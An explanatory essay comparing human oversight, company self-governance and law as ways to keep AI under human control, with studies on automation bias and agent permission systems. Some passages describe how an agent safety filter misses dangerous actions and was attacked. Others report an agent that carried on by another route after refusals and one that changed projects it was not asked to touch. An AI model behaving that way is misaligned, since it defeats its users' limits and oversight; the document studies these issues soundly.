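# The debate over human oversight, company self-governance and binding law as ways to keep people in control of AI

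## What is the disagreement, and what does control mean?

Human control of artificial intelligence means that people's decisions actually determine what an AI system does and whether it runs. People disagree about how to secure it. Many engineers trust designs in which a person approves what the system does, or watches it and can stop it. AI companies point to the rules, reviews and safety teams they use to oversee their own products. Critics of both approaches argue that only law is enough, enforced by a public authority that can fine a company or ban a product. Much of the argument now concerns AI agents, which are systems that plan many steps and carry them out with tools, without instructions for each step.

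Paying bills is an ordinary job for such a system. Computer Weekly, reporting on Singapore's guidance for agents, says they can make payments without direct human intervention. Suppose a manufacturing firm gives an agent access to its mailbox, purchase orders and bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers on time. An invoice arrives by email, apparently from a steel supplier, with new bank details but everything else in order. The agent updates its records and sends 40,000 euros to the new account, which belongs to a thief.

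An accounts clerk could have stopped the theft if the payment had needed her approval and her screen had shown that the account number was new. The finance manager could have stopped it if he had been watching the queue and the transfer had been slow enough. The treasurer could have barred payments to any account that nobody had checked by telephone. The company that trained the model could have trained it to treat such emails with suspicion, or refused to sell it for this use, and a legislature could have required the company to do either. These people see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. A clerk who approved the plan "pay this week's steel invoices" would have approved the fraudulent payment along with the others.

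### Three levels of control

The story involves three levels of control. The clerk, the finance manager and the treasurer are operators, who control, or fail to control, one running system. Their employer is at the same level because it uses the agent but did not make it. The AI company controls its models when its own decisions determine what it trains, who may use the resulting models and when they are retired. Society controls the company when the decisions of legislatures, courts and agencies determine what the company may build and sell.

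Control always belongs to someone and applies at some level, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they observe that people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The manufacturing firm, for example, lost control of one payment but can still switch the agent off. The reverse can also happen. Every clerk in every firm could have a perfect stop button while nobody outside the AI company had any say in what it trained next. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat this as a separate problem, which they call collective control. They approach it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

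Chin and colleagues use the word "control" more broadly than most parties to this dispute. For them, control depends on whether people get what they set out to get, so people can lose it through disruption alone, with no machine in charge of anything. Engineers, companies and lawmakers are arguing over control in a narrower sense, in which people decide what an AI system does and whether it runs.

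Control over whether an AI system runs is harder to secure than it sounds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on essential services afterwards. If a firm has let go the staff who used to pay its suppliers, shutting down the system that replaced them becomes less practical every month.

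### Oversight is an activity, control is a result

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system with the ability to understand, correct, override or stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as supervision by at least one human, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, meaning that someone is assigned and trained to do it, and that it succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

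Oversight and control can each exist without the other. An auditor who reads the agent's log every Friday oversees it and can have its settings changed, but cannot stop a payment it made on Tuesday. A cap in the bank's software blocks a large payment even when nobody is watching. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for a person to supervise but which engineers control by setting its limits beforehand.

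Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight differently. For them, control is operational, comes before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failure. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and aims at detection, repair and better incentives. In their terms, the clerk's approval is control. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses "oversight" in the broader sense. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current text, lists a "stop" button under human oversight. Because usage varies, readers can easily think that authors disagree when they do not.

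Philosophers of "meaningful human control" have proposed a test for whether people have control or only a procedure that looks like it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to agents. The first condition, tracking, requires that the system respond to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would have behaved differently had the reasons been different. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understand it and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. Some reasons are close to the act, such as an invoice falling due today, and others are more distant, such as a firm's policy of paying only people it knows. The agent in the example responded perfectly to the due date but not at all to the policy, so an observer who checked only whether it paid on time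 would have called it well controlled.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers classify oversight designs by the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. A human over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews the results in aggregate.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal one. When a person is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but she can prevent or change the outcome. The practical difference is what happens when she does nothing. A well-known scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves next to one that allows the human a limited time to veto, as though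 one were only slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux object that the person's role has changed in kind. On the clerk's screen, a 40,000-euro payment that needs her consent may look nearly identical to one that leaves in an hour unless she objects, but if she is ill that day, only the second payment is made.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that each gave the person a different role. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm. With autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning, the person's responses become training material. The user of an agent may now have all three roles at once, while also wanting the job finished quickly.

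Over-the-loop designs address a problem that Baum and colleagues illustrate with a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would save her little work, but if she only looks at patterns from time to time, she will miss the confidential result that went to a journalist. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, let the agent work within them, then inspect what happened and revise them. Baum and Laux classify this as an "anticipatory" on-the-loop design. They explain that it is more than ordinary software design because the person keeps returning to a live system and can change its limits in response to what it did.

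One system can combine all these positions. The firm might require approval for payments above 10,000 euros and have a manager monitor smaller ones as they go through, while the treasurer sets the threshold and reviews the exceptions each month.

### What a reviewer needs

Baum and Laux state explicitly that a person in the loop who clicks "approve" on everything does not count as an overseer. Sterz and colleagues reason that, because oversight is meant to reduce risk, a reviewer needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, but a reviewer who completely lacks any one of the four is not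 effective.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, adopted this scheme with small changes. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the term "agency" where Sterz and colleagues use "self-control", and adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time and let them override a system without fear of the consequences. Together, the two works yield five practical conditions: usable evidence, time, authority, a means of changing the outcome, and a motive to use it.

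Evidence is usable if it lets the reviewer recognise the risk and know which action would avert it. She needs to see that the account number changed, but she does not need to understand the model's inner workings.

Reviewers need enough time for each case and must be able to stay attentive. A few seconds per case is too short to exercise judgment, and Sterz and colleagues add that a job can be so uneventful that any normal person's mind will wander. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. More staff may not help with some agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether people can always override systems whose actions are consequential and irreversible.

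People can have formal authority to overrule a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because the managers feared scrutiny from above. The checklist's remedy is a "stop-the-line" right, a formal power to halt the whole system without reprisal.

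People overseeing an AI system need a working way to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for broken stop buttons and for workplaces where nobody acts on what the reviewer does. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an outside advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

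Motive is the condition designers can do least about. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees passed the notices on without checking them properly.

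The list of reviewers' abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act covers only some of these conditions, leaving out time and motive. It includes understanding the system, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it safely. It also includes staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Sterz and colleagues wrote about individual reviewers, but their conditions also apply to companies and public agencies. A company's safety team needs evidence, time before a launch, authority to delay it, and a reason to do so. Manheim and Homewood doubt that the last condition is met, because firms have incentives to hide failures or not to look hard for them. A public agency without technical staff lacks the evidence it needs.

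### The rival claims

The technical claim is that people control an AI system if competent people can monitor, correct and stop it through oversight built into the system, and that control requires nothing further from company policy or law. Those who hold this view are typically engineers and designers. The first criterion for a trustworthy system in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) is that no high-risk action can go through without human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs as the way to keep AI controllable. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agree almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expect to move to on-the-loop designs as confidence grows. People can rely on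 such designs without accepting the technical claim that they are enough.

The in-house claim is that people stay in control of AI if a company sets rules for its models, tests the models against them and acts on the results, without any duty that a public authority can enforce. This view is found mainly among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Chin and colleagues record that Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all include loss of control in their own safety policies. Some governments lean the same way for particular products. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) offers firms guidance on limiting agents' powers and choosing the points at which a human must approve, as its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains.

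Advocates of binding law argue that human oversight and company self-governance, even combined, do not keep people in control unless a public authority can impose duties and back them with penalties or prohibitions. The EU's legislature acted on a similar view when it passed the AI Act. The positions overlap in practice, since Article 14 of the Act requires technical oversight.

The technical and in-house claims are about what is enough to keep people in control of AI, while the binding-law claim is about what is necessary. Refuting the first two therefore doesn't establish the third, because something other than law, such as independent auditors, might supply what they lack. Someone can also accept the binding-law claim, believing that control is impossible without regulation, and still expect the regulation to fail.

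Human oversight, company self-governance and binding law also concern different levels of control, and much of the disagreement comes from applying a claim about one level to another. Someone can consistently believe that a good approval screen gives a clerk control over a payment agent but gives the public no control over the company that made the agent. Someone can also trust a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and still think that a hospital that buys one will understaff the review desk. A regulator might be excellent at forcing developers to disclose information but unable to stop a bad payment as it happens.

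But the levels depend on one another, so the claims cannot simply be assigned one to each. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* includes an interview about a defence project in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That rules out an on-the-loop design, whatever the technology could do. The Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff had a working override but lacked what only their superiors could give them. Anyone who defends the technical claim has to say who will guarantee that reviewers have time, authority and motive, and the answer will usually be an employer or a law.

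## How do human-in-the-loop designs work, and why might they be enough?

People who trust technical oversight usually want to combine several mechanisms rather than have one person approve everything an AI system does. A person decides on the few actions that matter most, software enforces limits on the rest, and someone reads the record afterwards. Each mechanism has an obvious gap on its own, so the case that they are enough depends on how they work together.

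A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, produced a general framework for human oversight of AI. In it, Gaube and colleagues separate the task from its oversight. Their main example is the task of finding bleeding in head scans, which involves an AI tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's procedures. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene, then repeat the cycle. Different overseers work at different speeds. A radiologist corrects the tool's wrong reading for one patient. A clinical safety officer notices a pattern of errors across many patients, and a hospital committee limits the tool to certain groups. A compliance officer can demand retraining to meet a legal duty.

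Monitoring works only if the warning signs are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. In the invoice fraud, the accounting system might never have recorded that the bank details were new, in which case the firm would need better data. If the system showed the change in small print and the clerk overlooked it, the firm would need a clearer screen. If she saw the change but took it for a routine update, she would need training.

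### From approval to the stop button

The simplest mechanism is approval before an action, in which the agent pauses and shows a person what it proposes to do. She needs the same evidence and authority as any reviewer, and she should also see any unresolved uncertainty, according to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025). Some products also let her change the proposed action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two settings in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the user to confirm an action, and the other hands control back so that she can change the details or add context first. With the second setting, the clerk could have put back the account number on file. The user decides before the agent acts, so there is nothing to undo at that point, but she has no way to take back a mistaken approval.

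Under monitoring by exception, an agent works without review until software detects a warning sign and flags the action for a person, who decides whether it goes ahead. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers. The person can stop the remaining steps, but those already completed stay in effect.

Some users also watch agents live. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 respondents who answered its questions on permissions, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents mid-task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, did less live monitoring. The developers gave agents small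 tasks and relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Some found it easier to stop an agent and start again with better instructions than to redirect it halfway.

With tiered permissions, a person decides before the work starts which kinds of action the agent may take freely, which need a check and which it may never take, instead of judging each action individually. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a version of this design for the company's coding agent. The agent may read and search files without asking, and it may edit files inside the project because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. An AI filter checks everything else, including system commands and web requests, and blocks what looks dangerous.

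Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues set similar limits. Almost all (98 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 62 per cent would never let an agent access sensitive data and 56 per cent would never give it full administrator rights. The manufacturing firm could let its agent read any invoice and pay known accounts up to a limit, but bar it from changing a supplier's bank details. If the treasurer later tightens a limit, the change affects only future payments.

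Designers can also make mistakes easier to undo. An agent can work on a copy of a file, or a bank can hold transfers until the evening, so that a person has time to inspect the result and cancel it completely. She can then judge what the agent did instead of predicting what it will do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether the user can undo an action, and require extra confirmation if not. One of their interviewees keeps backups and prefers to carry out deletions personally. However, delay doesn't help once a confidential file has reached an outsider, because nobody can recall it.

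Activity logs help when nobody was watching or the other mechanisms failed. A log shows which commands the agent ran, what it opened and who approved its actions. People can't undo anything through the log, but they can use it to trace the damage and decide whether to change the rules. In the same survey, 58 per cent of respondents wanted lasting records of this kind. A log needs to record actions because an agent's own account of its reasons is unreliable. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it is wrong about 10 per cent of the time but still confident.

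Engineers put the stop function outside the model, in software or hardware that works whatever the model does. In the first version of auto mode, the software stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and prompts the user to decide how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the process. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described a $5 million underwater vehicle that strayed off course in a controlled test until its kill switch activated. It strayed because engineers had extended its autonomy without repeating the usual tests. However, stopping a system does not undo its earlier actions, so if a treasurer halts a payment run halfway, the earlier payments have still gone out.

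### One reviewer and 2,000 actions

How much human-in-the-loop designs achieve depends largely on how they use a reviewer's time. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. If she checks every action, she has 14.4 seconds for each. If she detects 30 per cent of the harmful actions at that pace, she catches 6 and lets 14 through.

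Now a filter picks out the riskiest 200 actions for her and lets the other 1,800 proceed. This gives her 2.4 minutes for each action she reviews. If the 200 include 18 of the 20 harmful actions and she detects 80 per cent of those, she catches an average of 14.4 a day. The number of harmful actions that get through falls from 14 to 5.6, of which the filter misses 2 and she misses 3.6.

The number of harmful actions caught is the total number (20) times the share the filter selects (0.9) times the share of those the reviewer detects (0.8), which equals 14.4. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect the result most.

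| Case | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Reviewer's detection rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Good filter | 200 | 18 | 80% | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Good filter, but extra time does not help the reviewer | 200 | 18 | 30% | 5.4 | 14.6 |
| Filter no better than chance | 200 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 18.4 |

The filter's quality matters most because the reviewer cannot catch harmful actions she never sees. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 18 of the 20 harmful actions with the good filter and 2 with the useless one. If she detects 80 per cent of the harmful actions she sees, the filter has to select at least 8 of them to beat having no filter.

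The extra time also has to improve the reviewer's detection rate. If she still detects only 30 per cent of the harmful actions she sees, adding the good filter leaves the firm slightly worse off. She loses the extra time if the agent proposes 20,000 actions in the same proportions, because the filter then sends her 2,000 and she is back to 14.4 seconds for each. The calculations also treat all harmful actions as equally serious, although one of the 2 that the filter misses could do more damage than the other 19 combined.

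Anthropic's measurements suggest that a filter this good is possible, at least for coding. The first stage of its filter missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would receive about 187 actions, including 18 or 19 of the harmful ones. A slower second stage removes most of the false alarms but raises the miss rate to 17 per cent. With both stages, she would receive about 25 actions, 16 or 17 of them harmful. Both miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, which Anthropic also used to tune the first stage. The filter would probably miss more at a firm facing fraudsters who try to make their actions look routine.

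At these rates, software that blocked everything the first stage flagged would stop all 18 or 19 harmful actions, while a reviewer at 80 per cent detection would stop only about 15. But the software would also block some 168 legitimate actions every day. The reviewer's main contribution is to release those, though she also releases a few harmful ones. Her assumed detection rates may be too high as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the filter caught 89 per cent. It is therefore hard to defend human review of single commands by arguing that people spot danger better than software does.

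### The case for layered oversight

Defenders argue more convincingly that people should set the limits and focus their attention where the stakes are high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls this graduated autonomy. Depending on the length and stakes of the task, operators may review a plan, change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through. Developers already work this way. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues about letting an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another reads and approves every line of code that other systems depend on.

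Official advice also supports human oversight. Singapore's guidance for agents includes human approval points for high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Fintech News Singapore reports that payments are among the examples. IMDA also tells firms to audit their human oversight regularly to check that it still works. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from several countries advise governments and critical infrastructure operators. They call for layered defences and strict access controls, with a human in the loop, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*.

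*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* turns the idea into the hypothesis that an organisation runs a serious risk if it gives AI more authority than its testing, data controls, containment and human oversight can support. Under the same hypothesis, an organisation whose safeguards far exceed the authority it grants is spending resources on protection it does not need. The hypothesis is based on 18 interviews, which are consistent with it but cannot test it.

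How much defenders have to prove depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding kinds of success. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises bad outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The manufacturing firm needs someone to catch bad payments before they leave and a way to carry on if the agent breaks down, but it doesn't need synergy.

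Defenders also hold that most failures of oversight come from bad design, which engineers can fix. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Claude Code users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. People evidently object when asked about something they can judge. It is less clear whether they would catch a dangerous plan, since a user may reject a plan merely because she wants a different feature.

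Other fixes are more specific. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, then saw it carry on by another route and could not tell whether it still respected the limits. The researchers propose letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other, which a clearer division of roles could fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's filter, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Redesign clearly works for some failures, but it is still a conjecture that it works for most of them.

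People also have information that a filter lacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its filter had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a batch of proposed code changes) has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user can confirm what she meant, and asking her is quick.

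The same gap appears in ordinary work. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues consider security and ease of maintenance without being told, while agents tend to overlook whatever the instructions leave out. An agent can also do the wrong thing while staying within its permissions. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. In the invoice case, the clerk might know that the steel supplier always telephones before it changes banks, even if the firm's systems have no record of that habit.

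Finally, a person can answer for a decision. The developer who reads every line said that colleagues in meetings make decisions that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. This argument holds only if the person had a real chance to prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can otherwise scapegoat overseers for the failures of designers or of the organisation itself.

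These layers only work while they are switched on, and users often remove them. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. This mode ignores standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An employer's administrator can set the default mode for a whole organisation, but an individual user can switch modes with two keys.

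## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Human reviewers catch most errors they can spot by comparing two numbers, but miss most of those that require them to apply a rule. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures so they could plant errors. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct, with the original table on the same screen. They caught 82 per cent of simple copying mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the definitions in the instructions.

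The example of the reviewer with 2,000 agent actions a day assumed that she detects either 80 or 30 per cent of the harmful ones. Both rates are realistic, for different kinds of error. A clerk would probably notice a changed account number if the old one were shown next to it, but she would be much less likely to notice that a payment broke the firm's purchasing policy.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

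Automation bias includes both following a system's wrong recommendation and failing to act because the system gave no warning. Psychologists first studied both errors in aviation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they had the information to avoid them.

Radiologists make the same two kinds of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion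 was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when working with the AI.

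The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be, and no patient depended on the answers, so the detection rate in a hospital could be higher. It could also be lower, because attention fades when errors are rare, an effect that an experiment with an error in every third case cannot measure. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 100 a day, she meets one error every two working weeks. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school said that when people check a system every day and find nothing wrong, "your brain will tune out".

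*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnosis task in which correct AI advice made 223 health professionals about ten times as likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise graded 5 out of 10, and attributed the grade either to a colleague or to an AI. The exercise had five answers, each already marked right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. When the pupil deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it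 came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased this error by 22 per cent. When the pupil deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference.

The teachers were quite inaccurate even when they thought they were checking a person's work. Sánchez describes a similar result among doctors, whose accuracy suffered about equally whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or a human expert. A firm that replaced its AI with a junior clerk would still need someone to check the clerk's work, and would face much of the same problem.

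### Does the reviewer improve on the system?

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct answers. Suppose an AI system decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. A reviewer who reverses 40 per cent of its errors and 4 per cent of its correct answers fixes 8 cases and spoils about 3, so together they get about 85 right. If a better system gets 95 right, the same reviewer fixes 2 cases and spoils about 4, so together they get about 93 right, fewer than the system would alone.

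Review raises accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*,

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* is the share of correct answers she wrongly changes. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of errors, she can afford to spoil only about 4 correct answers in 1,000.

Experiments fit this pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. They measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much the result depended on which of the two was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination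 beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

The 2024 analysis left some room for optimism about newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain. Combinations of humans and AI also did well at creating content, but the losses came in decision tasks, which are closer to an overseer's work.

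Newer evidence does not support that optimism. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them not in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. This shortfall looks larger than the one from 2024, but it comes from only 171 results, and its margin of error (0.18 to 0.52) includes the older figure. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

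Goh and colleagues, whose work Sánchez reviews, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with ordinary reference material scored 74 per cent, those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have rejected good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists did so, giving an AI's predictions too little weight, and were no more accurate with them on average.

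People still have the advantage in some work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether social science results can be reproduced. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people alone. But AI systems have overtaken experts on many tests. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts answer about 65 per cent correctly and the leading model in 2026 about 94 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum. As systems improve, more reviewers will make results worse, on average, when they change them.

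Lower average performance does not settle whether to keep the reviewer. These studies mostly measure how well people perform a task with AI help, and their scores usually treat all errors as equally bad. An overseer has the narrower job of stopping serious harm. If she prevents one fatal overdose but causes ten needless delays, a hospital should want to keep her even though she makes its decisions less accurate overall.

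### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments have made human review a central safeguard without much evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how public bodies use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

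Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Police officers in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite mistake, often overruling algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky, where judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

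The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and must itself be accurate and fair if it does. The court could avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough because it relied on judges' discretion.

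Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. If a decision needs a lot of human discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement might make the results worse.

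For any use that combines human judgment with an algorithm, the agency would have to test whether people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use it, followed by monitoring after launch. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

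Human reviewers sometimes do catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. His first objection would be exaggerated if it meant that reviewers never help, but his proposal requires only that success should not be assumed, and the experiments since 2022 support that. An agency whose staff do catch errors could pass his test. His second objection would still partly apply, because even a perfect reviewer who corrected a surveillance system's mistakes would not make the surveillance just.

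### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who has little chance of preventing harm can still take the blame for it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green recounts that the companies behind the technology blamed the officers' procedure, and that the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy such an unreliable system.

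Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one.

A nominal reviewer can also weaken the legal rights of people affected by a decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe how companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure the public without showing that the human has any effect. They point out that some GDPR rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a nominal reviewer may escape the duties that come with them. European and British data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by stating that a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement. Someone who has lost a benefit would still have to find out how the reviewer worked to show that the review was a rubber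 stamp.

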